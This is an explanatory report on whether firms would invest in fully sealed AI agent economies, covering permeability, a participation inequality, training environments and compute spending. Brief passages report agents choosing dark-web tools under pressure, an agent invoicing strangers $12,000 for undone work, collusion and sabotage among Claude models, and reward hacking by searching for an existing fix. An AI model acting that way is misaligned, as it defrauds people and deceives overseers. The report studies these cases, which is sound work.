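# Why fully sealed AI agent economies may attract no productive investment

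## What a sealed agent economy is, and what can cross its boundary

An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, mostly without a human approving each deal. The body that runs it can connect it to the ordinary economy, so that the agents earn and spend real money, or seal it off, so that nothing an agent earns inside has any use outside. Sealing is appealing as a safety measure because it keeps a crash or fraud among the agents from spreading outside. But firms might see no reason to put anything valuable into a market they can take nothing out of.

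Suppose a logistics company is invited to run fifty purchasing agents in a sealed market. The agents will buy and sell data, forecasts and computing time, and the successful ones will accumulate the market's own currency, which can be spent only there. The company cannot sell this currency or use it to pay wages or taxes, but it must pay its model provider in dollars for every hour the agents run. It has to decide whether to send its best agents, some cheap ones, or none.

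Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on what agents will do to digital markets, define AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. The role of the principal matters most for investment, because the principal decides whether the agent runs at all. The *deployer* is the firm or person that pays to run an agent and on whose behalf it acts, in this case the logistics company. The *operator* runs the agent economy and sets its rules. *Credits* are the currency inside. *Productive investment* is spending on agents, computing power or tools that adds to what the economy can produce. Buying credits in the hope that their price will rise is speculation and does not count, since a market could have heavy trading in its own credits even if nobody had put a capable agent into it.

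### Origin and permeability

Most of the vocabulary for sealing comes from Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper written largely at Google DeepMind. They call an agent economy a "sandbox economy", after the walled-off part of a computer where engineers run programs they do not trust, and they classify such economies along two dimensions. The first is origin, which is whether somebody designs the economy or it arises spontaneously as more people adopt agents. The second is *permeability*, the extent to which events inside and outside the economy can affect each other. The two dimensions are independent, which gives four combinations.

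*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a good example of a designed and sealed economy. It put 100 agents in charge of a simulated town modelled on the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. The software accounted for every rupee, and even the tourists who brought money into town were entries in a ledger.

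A designed economy can also be open. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents haggle over the employees' belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then handed over the goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but goods changed hands on the basis of only one. Another version had the same design and used the same model for every agent, but its deals were never carried out. The same market therefore ran with both an open and a closed boundary.

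The experiment does not settle anything about incentives, because participants did not learn which version was real until the end, so nobody could hold back effort from the versions that did not count. It shows that agents will bargain perfectly well over goods that never change hands, but not whether people would have joined a market they *knew* to be closed. Anthropic gave each participant $100 to encourage them to join the experiment. A sequel repeated the pattern with books that employees wanted to give away. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes how the company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, for research only.

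Tomašev and colleagues expect the spontaneous and open combination by default. At the extreme, they point out, it amounts to AI agents simply taking part in the existing human economy. Parts of it are already visible. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a blockchain network where agents settle tiny payments and build lasting reputations without humans. An exchange designed that marketplace, but nobody designs the larger economy formed by many such marketplaces and the traffic between them.

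A spontaneous and sealed economy is harder to picture. The paper only hints that some impermeability might emerge by itself if humans and AIs found it awkward in practice to transact with each other. One can imagine agents settling small debts among themselves in tokens that no shop or bank accepts.

Sealing an agent economy is difficult, whether or not it is desirable, because no single actor controls permeability. Tomašev and colleagues, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, call it a collective property that results from human choices. An operator can refuse to exchange credits for dollars, but deployers may then sell each other their accounts for dollars on another website, and the operator may not be able to stop them. Everyone might prefer a sealed boundary, while each deployer would also like an exception for itself. The paper concludes that changing the degree of permeability means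 solving a collective action problem, and that impermeability may only ever be partial. The same passage calls permeability "the critical and controllable design variable", which is consistent with this conclusion if many actors share the control. A single operator probably has enough control to seal one small market, but does not have enough to seal an economy through which a large share of all business flows.

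### Reasons for sealing

The main reason is *contagion*, the spread of a failure from the agent economy to the human one. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person notices the first, so Tomašev and colleagues want the safeguards in place beforehand. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes. They attribute it to the interaction of automated traders, and warn that a similar event in a sufficiently permeable agent economy could spread to the human economy.

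The official account is a little different and, for this purpose, more useful. US regulators traced the trigger to one trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts as a hedge. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the trader used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders and others absorbed the first sales, but their trading raised the volume, and a higher volume made the program sell faster. Buyers ran short. The trouble then moved from futures into individual shares and the broad indexes, and the Dow Jones fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). So the seller at the start was a crude rule and not a clever machine, which weakens the comparison with advanced agents somewhat. The part that carries over is the link: a failure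 in one market reached another because money and prices passed freely between them. (Both markets already belonged to the human economy, so the episode says nothing about how well a wall would have held.)

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude models, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into failures of the whole system.

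Fraud is the other reason. Tomašev and colleagues note that exploitative behaviour stays contained in an impermeable sandbox, but in a permeable one it becomes real fraud with real victims. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), agents ran simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Under pressure to recover the losses, the agents often chose harmful tools, including dark-web activities, but nobody outside the simulation lost anything. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026), seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers outside the experiment more than $12,000 for work it had not done, though the experimenters voided the invoices at once.

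Sealing would also spare human jobs. Tomašev and colleagues think the displacement of workers is perhaps the most significant challenge a permeable economy poses. A sealed one would displace nobody, but only because it would do no work for people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, calls this trade-off the "leakage problem": an agent market gets its economic value from its ability to affect the real world, and every connection that lets it do so is also a route by which harm can escape. The paper recommends a middle course, a sandbox in which the operator defines, monitors and gates all inputs and outputs. Agents would reach outside data only through vetted interfaces, and a human would check payments, code and messages before they affected anything real. The paper acknowledges that a capable system might overwhelm or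 manipulate the humans doing the checking.

### Four channels

When an operator gates connections one by one, one has to ask what can get through rather than how permeable the economy is overall. The two papers discuss data, code, payments and messages. This report adds the split into four *channels* below because each channel offers a deployer a different kind of gain.

*Money* crosses the boundary through *redemption*, the exchange of credits for ordinary money. The *extractable share* is the fraction of its credits' face value that a deployer can turn into ordinary money. It is zero for the logistics company and close to one in an ordinary market. An operator could set it anywhere in between by charging a fee or limiting exchanges.

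*Work* means goods and services that cross the boundary. One example is the snowboard that changed owners after Project Deal. Another would be a delivery schedule that agents worked out inside the economy and a real warehouse then used.

*Information* covers whatever the deployer learns from taking part, including better-trained models, and the gain from it is the *information return*. Research simulations are run for this return. For example, *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, a 2026 paper on simulated economies, proposes using such economies to test taxes, market designs and company strategies before anyone uses them for real.

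*Reputation* is a record or rank that an agent earns inside the economy and that counts for something outside it. The gain from it is the *reputation return*. This return comes from what other people learn about the deployer, which distinguishes it from the information return, which comes from what the deployer learns. Tomašev and colleagues describe a way to carry reputation across a boundary quite easily. A marketplace signs a tamper-evident digital certificate of a seller's track record, the seller's agent keeps it, and any later buyer who trusts the marketplace can check it.

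An economy is *fully sealed* if all four channels are closed, and *sealed for money* if only the money channel is closed. The table shows what typically leaves each of four familiar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Money | Work | Information | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation for research | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Training environment | Closed | Closed | Open, as a better model | Closed |
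| Closed currency for sharing real goods | Closed | Open | Open | Open, mainly among members |
| Ordinary market | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The top row includes the simulated town in Pokhara and *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment in which agents for invented customers deal with agents for invented businesses. A training environment differs from these mainly in the form the information takes, since its developer gets an improved model rather than research findings. The closed currency, which members can spend on one another's goods but cannot exchange for cash, differs from the other rows because real benefits leave it but money does not. No row is closed in every column. Full sealing is a limiting case that even a simulation does not reach if somebody reads the results.

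The table covers what comes out of a sealed economy, but computing power always has to go in, and someone outside has to pay for it because chip makers and power companies don't take credits. The town simulation consumed 21.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and the cost of computing affected the study. Regmi and colleagues had planned 30 runs for each main condition, with a rule to drop to 15 if each run cost too much. They ended with nine, after moving the models onto hardware they hosted themselves and choosing longer runs over more of them. In the experiment by Bottleneck Labs, seven agents used around $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, spent $360 on real transactions, and earned no revenue. Those agents worked in the open economy, but closing the boundary would not have reduced their computing bill.

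An operator could supply the computing itself and let agents pay for it in credits; Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying some agent currencies to shared computing power. The operator, or whoever funds it, would still have to pay for that computing in dollars. A deployer that covers its own costs has reason to take part only if its total return at least equals those costs plus what its agents could have earned elsewhere. Economists call this a *participation condition*.

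People disagree about which channels must be open for a deployer to meet that condition. Critics of full sealing argue that firms will not commit capable agents or serious computing power to a market whose gains they cannot take out, so any useful agent economy must be partly open. Tomašev and colleagues themselves remark that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless". Some would answer that research, testing and better-trained models benefit the deployer enough to justify the investment, even if no money comes out. Others would argue that a good reputation earned inside the economy wins customers outside it. A compromise view is that the money can stay sealed in if the work is let out, because people will pay to run agents whose products they can use.

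## The argument that firms will not invest where gains cannot leave

Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless" when discussing whether AI agents should have their own currency, which would help insulate everything else from high-speed machine trading. They argue that even this currency would have to connect with existing markets and financial rules, because agents will deal with people and ordinary businesses as well as with each other. Earlier in the paper, they write that a sandbox may never be fully sealed off, at least "not if it is to have value".

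In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues describe a broader "leakage problem" that covers code and messages as well as money. They also object that full insulation "limits economic realism", but this objection concerns how well the market would work as a test, not who would pay for it.

Both papers assert that a sealed market would lack value and then turn to the design of the openings. Neither shows that firms would not invest in one. That does not follow automatically, because a market's value to the world can differ from its value to the firms that pay to take part. For example, firms spend little on some research that would help everybody, but a great deal on advertising whose effects mostly cancel out. *Virtual Agent Economies* presumably means that a sealed market would be "useless" *as an economy*, since it also mentions impermeable economies built for safe experimentation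 and suggests that higher-risk sectors may require agents to go through one before release.

### The premises

The investment claim therefore needs an argument of its own. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. A capable agent costs its deployer real money to run, and it often takes up computing power or staff time that could earn money elsewhere.
2. A deployer will commit the agent only if it expects to get back at least that much.
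3. The deployer lives outside the agent economy, so a gain counts only if it gets out.
4. No gain gets out of a fully sealed economy.
5. So deployers will commit no capable agents, and a market without capable agents will produce little that anybody wants.

The part about where the deployer lives is easy to pass over, but the argument would fail without it. Closed economies are not short of investment in general. The world economy trades with nobody, and people invest in it constantly, because they live in it and can eat, wear and drive what it produces. An agent economy has no residents of this kind. Its agents consume computing power and data only in order to do more work for somebody else, and that somebody is on the far side of the boundary. (If agents owned wealth and wanted things for themselves, the argument would be much weaker.)

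### The participation condition

The participation condition is an inequality. A deployer takes part if

*eF* + *B* ≥ *c* + *p*

where *F* is the face value of the credits that an agent earns in a month, *e* is the extractable share, *B* is everything else the deployer gains outside, *c* is the cost of running the agent, and *p* is the profit it would have made elsewhere.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that come from neither paper, that each agent costs its deployer $900 a month to run and $300 a month in forgone outside profit. The agent earns 3,000 credits a month, each with a face value of one dollar. If we assume for now that the deployer gains nothing else, so *B* is zero, then 3,000 × *e* must be at least $1,200 for the deployer to break even, which requires an *e* of at least 0.4.

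| Extractable share | Money taken out per agent | Result after the $900 bill | Result after the $300 forgone as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$900 | −$1,200 |
| 0.2 | $600 | −$300 | −$600 |
| 0.3 | $900 | $0 | −$300 |
| 0.4 | $1,200 | +$300 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $1,800 | +$900 | +$600 |

At a share of 0.3, the agent covers its bills, but the deployer would still do better to use it elsewhere. At a share of zero, the logistics company with its fifty agents would pay $45,000 a month in bills and forgo another $15,000, in return for 150,000 credits it couldn't use, so it would send no agents. The operator could not change this by offering more credits, because any number of them would still be worth nothing to the company.

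The result at a share of zero hardly depends on these numbers. If computing became ten times cheaper, the running cost would fall to $90 and the break-even share to 0.13, but a deployer that could extract nothing would still lose money. The forgone $300 is more doubtful, because a firm can copy software and use the same agent inside the market and elsewhere. The firm gives up outside profit only when something the agent needs is scarce, such as computing capacity or the staff who supervise it. Without that forgone profit, the break-even share would be 0.3 instead of 0.4, and a deployer with a share of zero would still lose $900.

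Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, made a similar calculation for a case outside agent economies. Economists often pay people online to do small, tedious tasks, such as adding numbers or decoding letters, and the researchers tested whether a participant could profit by handing the work to a language model. They gave eight such tasks to 23 models, 20 times each, and assumed a payment of 25 cents per correct answer. For every model, the payments exceeded the computing costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the largest net gain, $3.92 per task. It got 82.5 percent of the answers right, earning about $4.13, and its computing cost roughly 20 cents.

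On those figures a participant could lose 95 percent of the payment and still break even, so 0.4 has no special significance. A deployer with high margins will accept a nearly closed boundary that one with low margins will reject. But if the payment had come in tokens the participant could never spend, all 23 models would have lost money.

The argument is about *capable* agents. The inequality shows that they are the hardest to attract, because they usually cost the most to run and have the best offers elsewhere. In Belotti and colleagues' March 2026 price list, a million tokens of output cost 40 cents from the cheapest model and $25 from the most expensive. A firm that can take nothing out might still send a cheap agent that would otherwise sit idle, out of curiosity, because it risks only a few dollars. *Distributional AGI Safety* makes the same observation about ordinary business, where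 a frontier model's extra benefit rarely justifies its cost and firms often settle for something "good enough". A sealed market would therefore probably still attract agents, but mostly those cheap enough that their deployers could afford to lose the money spent running them.

The last step of the argument overstates how certain it is that such a market would be worthless. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the cheaper models that Belotti and colleagues tested, got 78 percent of the answers right, and twenty attempts cost 3 cents. Cheap agents may be enough for routine work, so the conclusion is more likely to hold for work that only expensive models can do.

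### Agents and the firms that pay for them

Making agents want credits would not by itself give anyone a reason to fund them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that aligning agents with explicit rewards, paid in a virtual currency, may be easier than aligning them with human values in general. They also describe how crediting each agent for its useful contributions would encourage agents to improve and specialise. Such rewards may motivate the agents, but an agent that specialises in checking contracts, for example, still needs somebody to pay for its training and computing, and that person cannot spend the credits.

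Experimental economists faced a version of this problem when they wanted laboratory participants to care about worthless tokens. Their standard solution is induced value theory, which Vernon Smith set out in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter promises to exchange the tokens for cash at a known rate, so participants who value cash also value the tokens.

In the market experiments that Smith (1980) describes in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, each buyer receives a private schedule of what the experimenter will pay for the first unit of an imaginary commodity, the second unit, and so on. The buyer keeps the difference between that payment and the market price, and so keeps buying until the payment for one more unit has fallen to the price. This creates real demand for the imaginary commodity, but the demand depends on the buyer's right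 to claim the money. Without that right, Smith remarks, a participant would have no more reason to buy than an investor in Chrysler shares who had no claim on Chrysler's earnings or assets. He says the same of bonds, options and even paper money, whose value comes from the rights they convey, whereas a credit in a fully sealed economy conveys no rights outside it.

Smith notes that his principle that people always prefer more of the reward applies only to *costless* choices, and that following an auction is tiring. Experimenters therefore usually pay a small commission on each trade (5 cents in two experiments he reports) and try to keep the rewards large relative to the effort. The participation condition likewise requires that tokens be redeemable for enough to cover the effort of taking part.

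He also concedes that people will sometimes play for make-believe profits because they enjoy the game. This is an exception to the argument, since hobbyists might well run agents in a sealed market for fun, as people already play computer games whose currencies they never cash in. A finance director seems less likely to approve $45,000 a month for that reason.

In Smith's laboratory, the person who does the work also keeps the cash. In an agent economy, the agent does the work and someone else keeps the money, and recent experiments suggest that the agent hardly needs payment. Belotti and colleagues' models were 68.6 percent accurate when told they would earn 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1 percent accurate when told they would earn nothing, a difference easily explained by chance.

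Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had models divide 100 points between two accounts 25 times, at changing exchange rates. The prompt described a payment rule, but the payment was hypothetical, so the points were worth nothing. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still scored 1.000 on an index where 1 means that every choice is consistent with maximising a single goal. People in comparable experiments are less consistent, averaging between 0.881 and 0.980.

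*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether non-monetary rewards improve models' work. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and the ranking derived for each model was stable enough to predict 94 percent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Language-model judges, who could not see the promise, preferred the entry written for the better-liked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 percent of comparisons.

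The two 2026 papers disagree about why rewards fail. Belotti and colleagues think that language models have no effort to hold back, since the same computation runs whatever the prompt promises. That can't be the whole story if an exhortation improves the work, and Zhou and Ackerman also found that models wrote *worse* entries when winning would fund something harmful. Part of the difference may lie in the tasks, because a sum is either right or wrong and an essay can always be better. On either account, though, telling an agent what to do works better than offering it something. (Neither experiment trained a model on rewards, which might well make it pursue credits. That would still be an instruction from the deployer, delivered by another route.)

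An operator could therefore run a sealed market in which every agent trades diligently and still struggle to find anyone to supply the agents. Credits that cannot leave the market give people no incentive to pay for agents, even though the agents will trade without needing credits as motivation.

Penalties have the same weakness as rewards. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks and forfeit it if they act maliciously or negligently. If the stake is in credits that the deployer could never have redeemed, the deployer loses nothing outside the sealed economy when the agent forfeits it. Losing the stake may still keep the agent from trading, but it gives the deployer little reason to build a careful agent.

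### New money and trapped earnings

The argument so far applies to a deployer deciding whether to bring something into the economy. It is weaker for a deployer whose agents have already accumulated credits, because that deployer faces a different decision.

The closest parallel in economics concerns taxes on foreign profits. When Hartman (1981) wrote *Tax Policy and Foreign Direct Investment*, the United States generally taxed the profits of a company's foreign subsidiary only when the company brought them home. Hartman argued that a higher tax would not change how much most firms invested abroad, although many economists assumed it would discourage them. Suppose the tax takes 30 cents of every dollar brought home. A firm can bring a dollar home now and invest the remaining 70 cents, or reinvest the whole dollar abroad and pay the 30 percent later, on a larger sum. The tax shrinks both results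 by the same proportion, so whatever the tax rate, the firm should reinvest abroad whenever the return there, after local tax, is higher than the return at home.

The same reasoning applies to credits. A deployer with 3,000 credits and an extractable share of 0.4 can cash them in for $1,200, which grows to $1,260 at an outside return of 5 percent. If it leaves them in the market and they grow by 10 percent, it can take out $1,320 later. At a share of 0.1, the two amounts are $315 and $330. Leaving the credits in the market is better in both cases because the deployer can extract the same share of them now or later.

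When the share is zero, both amounts are zero, so the deployer has no financial reason to prefer either. It also loses nothing by letting its agents spend the credits on data or tools from other agents. A sealed market could therefore have brisk internal reinvestment for a long time, and someone looking only at its ledger might conclude that firms were investing in it.

Hartman separates "mature" subsidiaries, which grow out of their own earnings, from "immature" ones, which still depend on funds from the parent company, and finds that the exit tax does deter investment in the immature ones. Sinn (1990), in *Taxation and the Birth of Foreign Subsidiaries*, concludes that taxes on bringing profits home reduce a subsidiary's "birth weight", or starting capital. If deployers likewise put in less when they expect their gains to be trapped, a nearly sealed market would start small and grow mainly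 from its own earnings, and a fully sealed one would have trouble starting at all.

Hartman's data are consistent with his distinction but do not prove it. In 1979, reinvested earnings made up about 88 percent of US direct investment in separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. But he had only totals, so he could not see which firms were reinvesting and which were sending new funds. Firms may also have reinvested simply because business abroad was good.

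The parallel does not extend to running costs. A foreign subsidiary can use its trapped profits to pay local workers and suppliers in the local currency, but an agent in a sealed market has running costs in dollars, which are $900 a month in the illustration. Trapped earnings can add to what the agents own inside the market but cannot pay these costs. Each further month of operation requires new money, so the deployer faces the original investment decision again.

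A deployer might join a sealed market because it expects the operator to unseal it. Hartman makes a similar point about firms, which keep more of their profits abroad while they expect the exit tax to disappear. If the deployer sees a 40 percent chance that the operator will one day redeem all credits at full value, and expects no redemption otherwise, its expected share is 0.4. It then just breaks even in the illustration, ignoring delay and risk. A black market in accounts would have a similar effect because it would raise the true extractable share above zero, whatever the operator's rules. The argument therefore applies in full only to a seal that works and that deployers believe will last.

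### What "sealed" has to mean

The most serious objection is that the argument may be true only because of how it defines its terms. If an economy is closed on every channel, *e* and *B* are both zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero, while the right side is positive for any agent that costs something to run. It follows without any evidence that no firm will take part for profit, because "fully sealed" just means that the firm gets nothing. The remaining exceptions come from outside the market's own returns: somebody enjoys the game, a regulator makes participation compulsory, an outside body pays, or deployers bet that the seal won't last.

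In this form, the argument rules out sealing an agent economy completely and waiting for private firms to invest in it. That plan might look sensible on paper, but few people are likely to propose it, so the argument applies to almost no real proposals.

If "sealed" means sealed only for money, the argument is an empirical claim that could be false. The extractable share is still zero, but *B* now includes whatever the deployer gains from work, information and reputation. In the illustration, these gains must reach $1,200 per agent per month to justify taking part. If the logistics company's agents work out delivery schedules inside the market that save its real warehouses $1,500 per agent per month, the company should take part even though it will never redeem a credit. If it gains only knowledge of how such markets behave, worth perhaps $200 per agent, it should stay out. The definition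 of "sealed" doesn't settle which case is more common.

Nobody would pay to join a market closed on every channel, so a useful market must let something out. Any of the four channels might do, so it doesn't follow that firms must be able to take out money. A market closed on every channel is easy to confuse with one closed only to money, especially in the two papers by Tomašev and colleagues, where "useless" appears in a discussion of currencies but the leakage problem concerns every kind of contact with the real world.

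The claim about money also has to be about how much firms invest. The inequality applies to each additional agent, and the benefits other than money may shrink as a firm adds more of them. The logistics company might learn enough from its first two agents to justify their $2,400 a month, and almost nothing more from the other forty-eight. To refute the argument, firms would therefore have to keep paying for large numbers of capable agents, month after month, in a market from which they could never take money. A few firms with a couple of agents each would not be enough.

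## The reply that research, testing and training are return enough

AI developers might find this argument puzzling, because their firms already pay a great deal for environments that no money can leave. A developer that wants its model to handle spreadsheets or travel bookings buys a closed copy of the relevant program or website and runs the model in it thousands of times. The model earns nothing there that anyone could spend, but the developer pays because it keeps what the model learns. In the participation condition, *e* is zero, but *B*, here the information return, is large enough to cover the costs.

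### How a training environment works

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build these environments. They describe reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model accordingly.

Training begins with a task, which is an instruction paired with a grader. In one example, the environment is a clone of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters, and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. The model attempts the task many times, perhaps 64 or 128, clicking through the pages before giving an answer. The grader, usually a program or another language model with a checklist, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps it took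 in successful attempts more likely.

The software works by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. If 2 of 64 attempts find the right listing, it can reinforce whatever those two did differently. If all 64 fail, or all succeed, there is no such difference to reinforce and the developer has wasted the computing time. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and may drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent.

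The answers have no use afterwards because the listings are not real, but the developer can copy the improved model's weights out of the environment and run the model for paying customers. The model is therefore an export that closing the money channel does not stop.

Training in a sealed economy can produce a defective model. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the grader without doing the task. A coding model that has to fix a bug might search the project's history for a later version where a programmer had already fixed it. Training then reinforces the cheating, and the developer exports that habit along with everything else the model learned.

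### What developers pay

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complicated as Slack, the workplace messaging program. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The largest figure in their study comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Because this spending had only been discussed, the figure is better evidence of Anthropic's ambitions than of the size of the market.

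The price of a task also leaves out the cost of using it. Mechanize, a startup in this business, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. Adding the purchase price brings the total to roughly $2,600 to $4,400 for a typical task, more than half of which pays for running the model inside a closed environment. Developers thus routinely commit computing power to closed environments, which critics of sealing doubt that firms will do.

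More recent figures suggest that demand has grown. Halluminate, a nine-person company, sells environments for financial work to four of the top US AI developers. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that the company puts its annualised revenue in the middle of the eight-figure range, which would be around $50 million. An annualised figure extrapolates from a shorter period and can overstate a young company's revenue, but even half that amount would be a lot for nine people selling simulated finance software.

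Investors have followed customers into this market. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In the same month Mercor, which used to sell mostly data labelled by people, bought the environment maker Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million to build whole simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*), which are closer to an agent economy than a single cloned website is. These deals are weaker evidence than Halluminate's sales, because an investor in a supplier is betting on future demand, whereas a customer has decided the environment is worth its price now.

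### Research computing and sealed computing

AI companies spend much less on environments than on computing, and the split of that computing between research and customers seems at first to favour the reply even more. Epoch AI has estimated the split for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and has made a similar estimate for OpenAI. The last column is calculated from the other two.

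| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares. The American figures are less certain because they come from press reports of internal numbers, some of which are projections. Still, all four companies devoted more computing to research and training than to work that earned revenue.

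The research column, though, gives only an upper limit on what these companies spend in sealed environments, and actual spending is probably far lower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, on synthetic data, on testing ideas and on models the companies never released. Even a final run includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text and does not act in any environment. Some of the experiments do use environments, however, so the final-run percentages can't be used as the limit instead.

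The balance may also be moving towards customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for its research computing in the same year, roughly double the 2025 figure. Taken together, these numbers imply that research would fall from well over half of OpenAI's computing to under two fifths in a single year. (They come from different reports, which may not count the same things, so the size of the fall is very rough.)

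Anthropic has probably also shifted more of its computing to serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports costs for the first half of 2026 that already exceed the $6.8 billion Epoch AI estimates the company spent on computing in all of 2025. Revenue grew much faster, from about $4.5 billion in 2025 to $16.286 billion in those six months, and earning it requires computing to run the models customers use. So AI companies will pay billions for research, testing and training, but a growing share of their computing seems to go to work that customers pay for.

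### Three closed markets and who paid for them

A cloned website usually has one agent and no trade, so it is a poor model of an economy. A few organisations have built closed or nearly closed markets with many agents, and these are better evidence.

In Project Swap, a book exchange that Anthropic reported in September 2026, employees in six offices each had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes. An agent then went onto a trading floor to find each of them a suitable book. To measure how well the agents represented people, Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books. The agent's ranking matched its person's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. When it re-ran the trading floors, it found that the choice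 of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did, which is useful information for a company that sells models. The re-runs produced nothing but information, and Anthropic evidently thought that was worth the computing.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes two markets built at Princeton University in which no real goods or money changed hands. In one, five firms run by language models sell a single good to 50 simulated customers for a simulated year. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 a unit plus $2 a day in overheads, and leaves the market permanently if it runs out of cash. When customers compared three firms at a time, 87 percent of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, because they kept undercutting each other until they were selling below cost. The figure was 67 percent for GPT-5.4 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the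 other market, twelve sellers offer used cars, and a single fraudster controls up to nine of them. When the fraudster controlled three sellers, those three took less than 5 percent of revenue. With nine, they took between 10 and 17 percent, depending on which model the buyers used.

Karten and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, inside these markets. Its score on a scale that combines stability, resistance to fraud, consumer welfare and profit rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of the 20 models they compared. The next best model scored 0.72 and was 45 times larger. In the price-cutting market, 68 percent of the untrained competitors survived alongside the trained model, up from none. The researchers devised the scale themselves and tested the model in the kinds of market it had trained in, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold outside them. Even so, this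 is a clear case of a closed market producing a better agent that can be taken out of it.

It was also cheap. Training for the price-cutting market took about 24 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Epoch AI assumes that renting the slightly older H100 costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, which puts a day on two chips at $72 to $144. This supports the reply, because almost any return would justify that cost, but it also suggests that a firm can learn a lot from a closed market while investing very little in it.

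The simulated town in Pokhara used far more computing and produced findings instead of a model. When Regmi and colleagues increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.62 times, but wages hardly moved and owners changed the prices of only 0.3 percent of menu items. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents, who still held 96.7 percent of the money 13 simulated days later. Trapped credits may therefore produce less internal reinvestment than a deployer's incentives would suggest, at least with agents like these. Replacing the underlying language model changed every outcome measured, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect.

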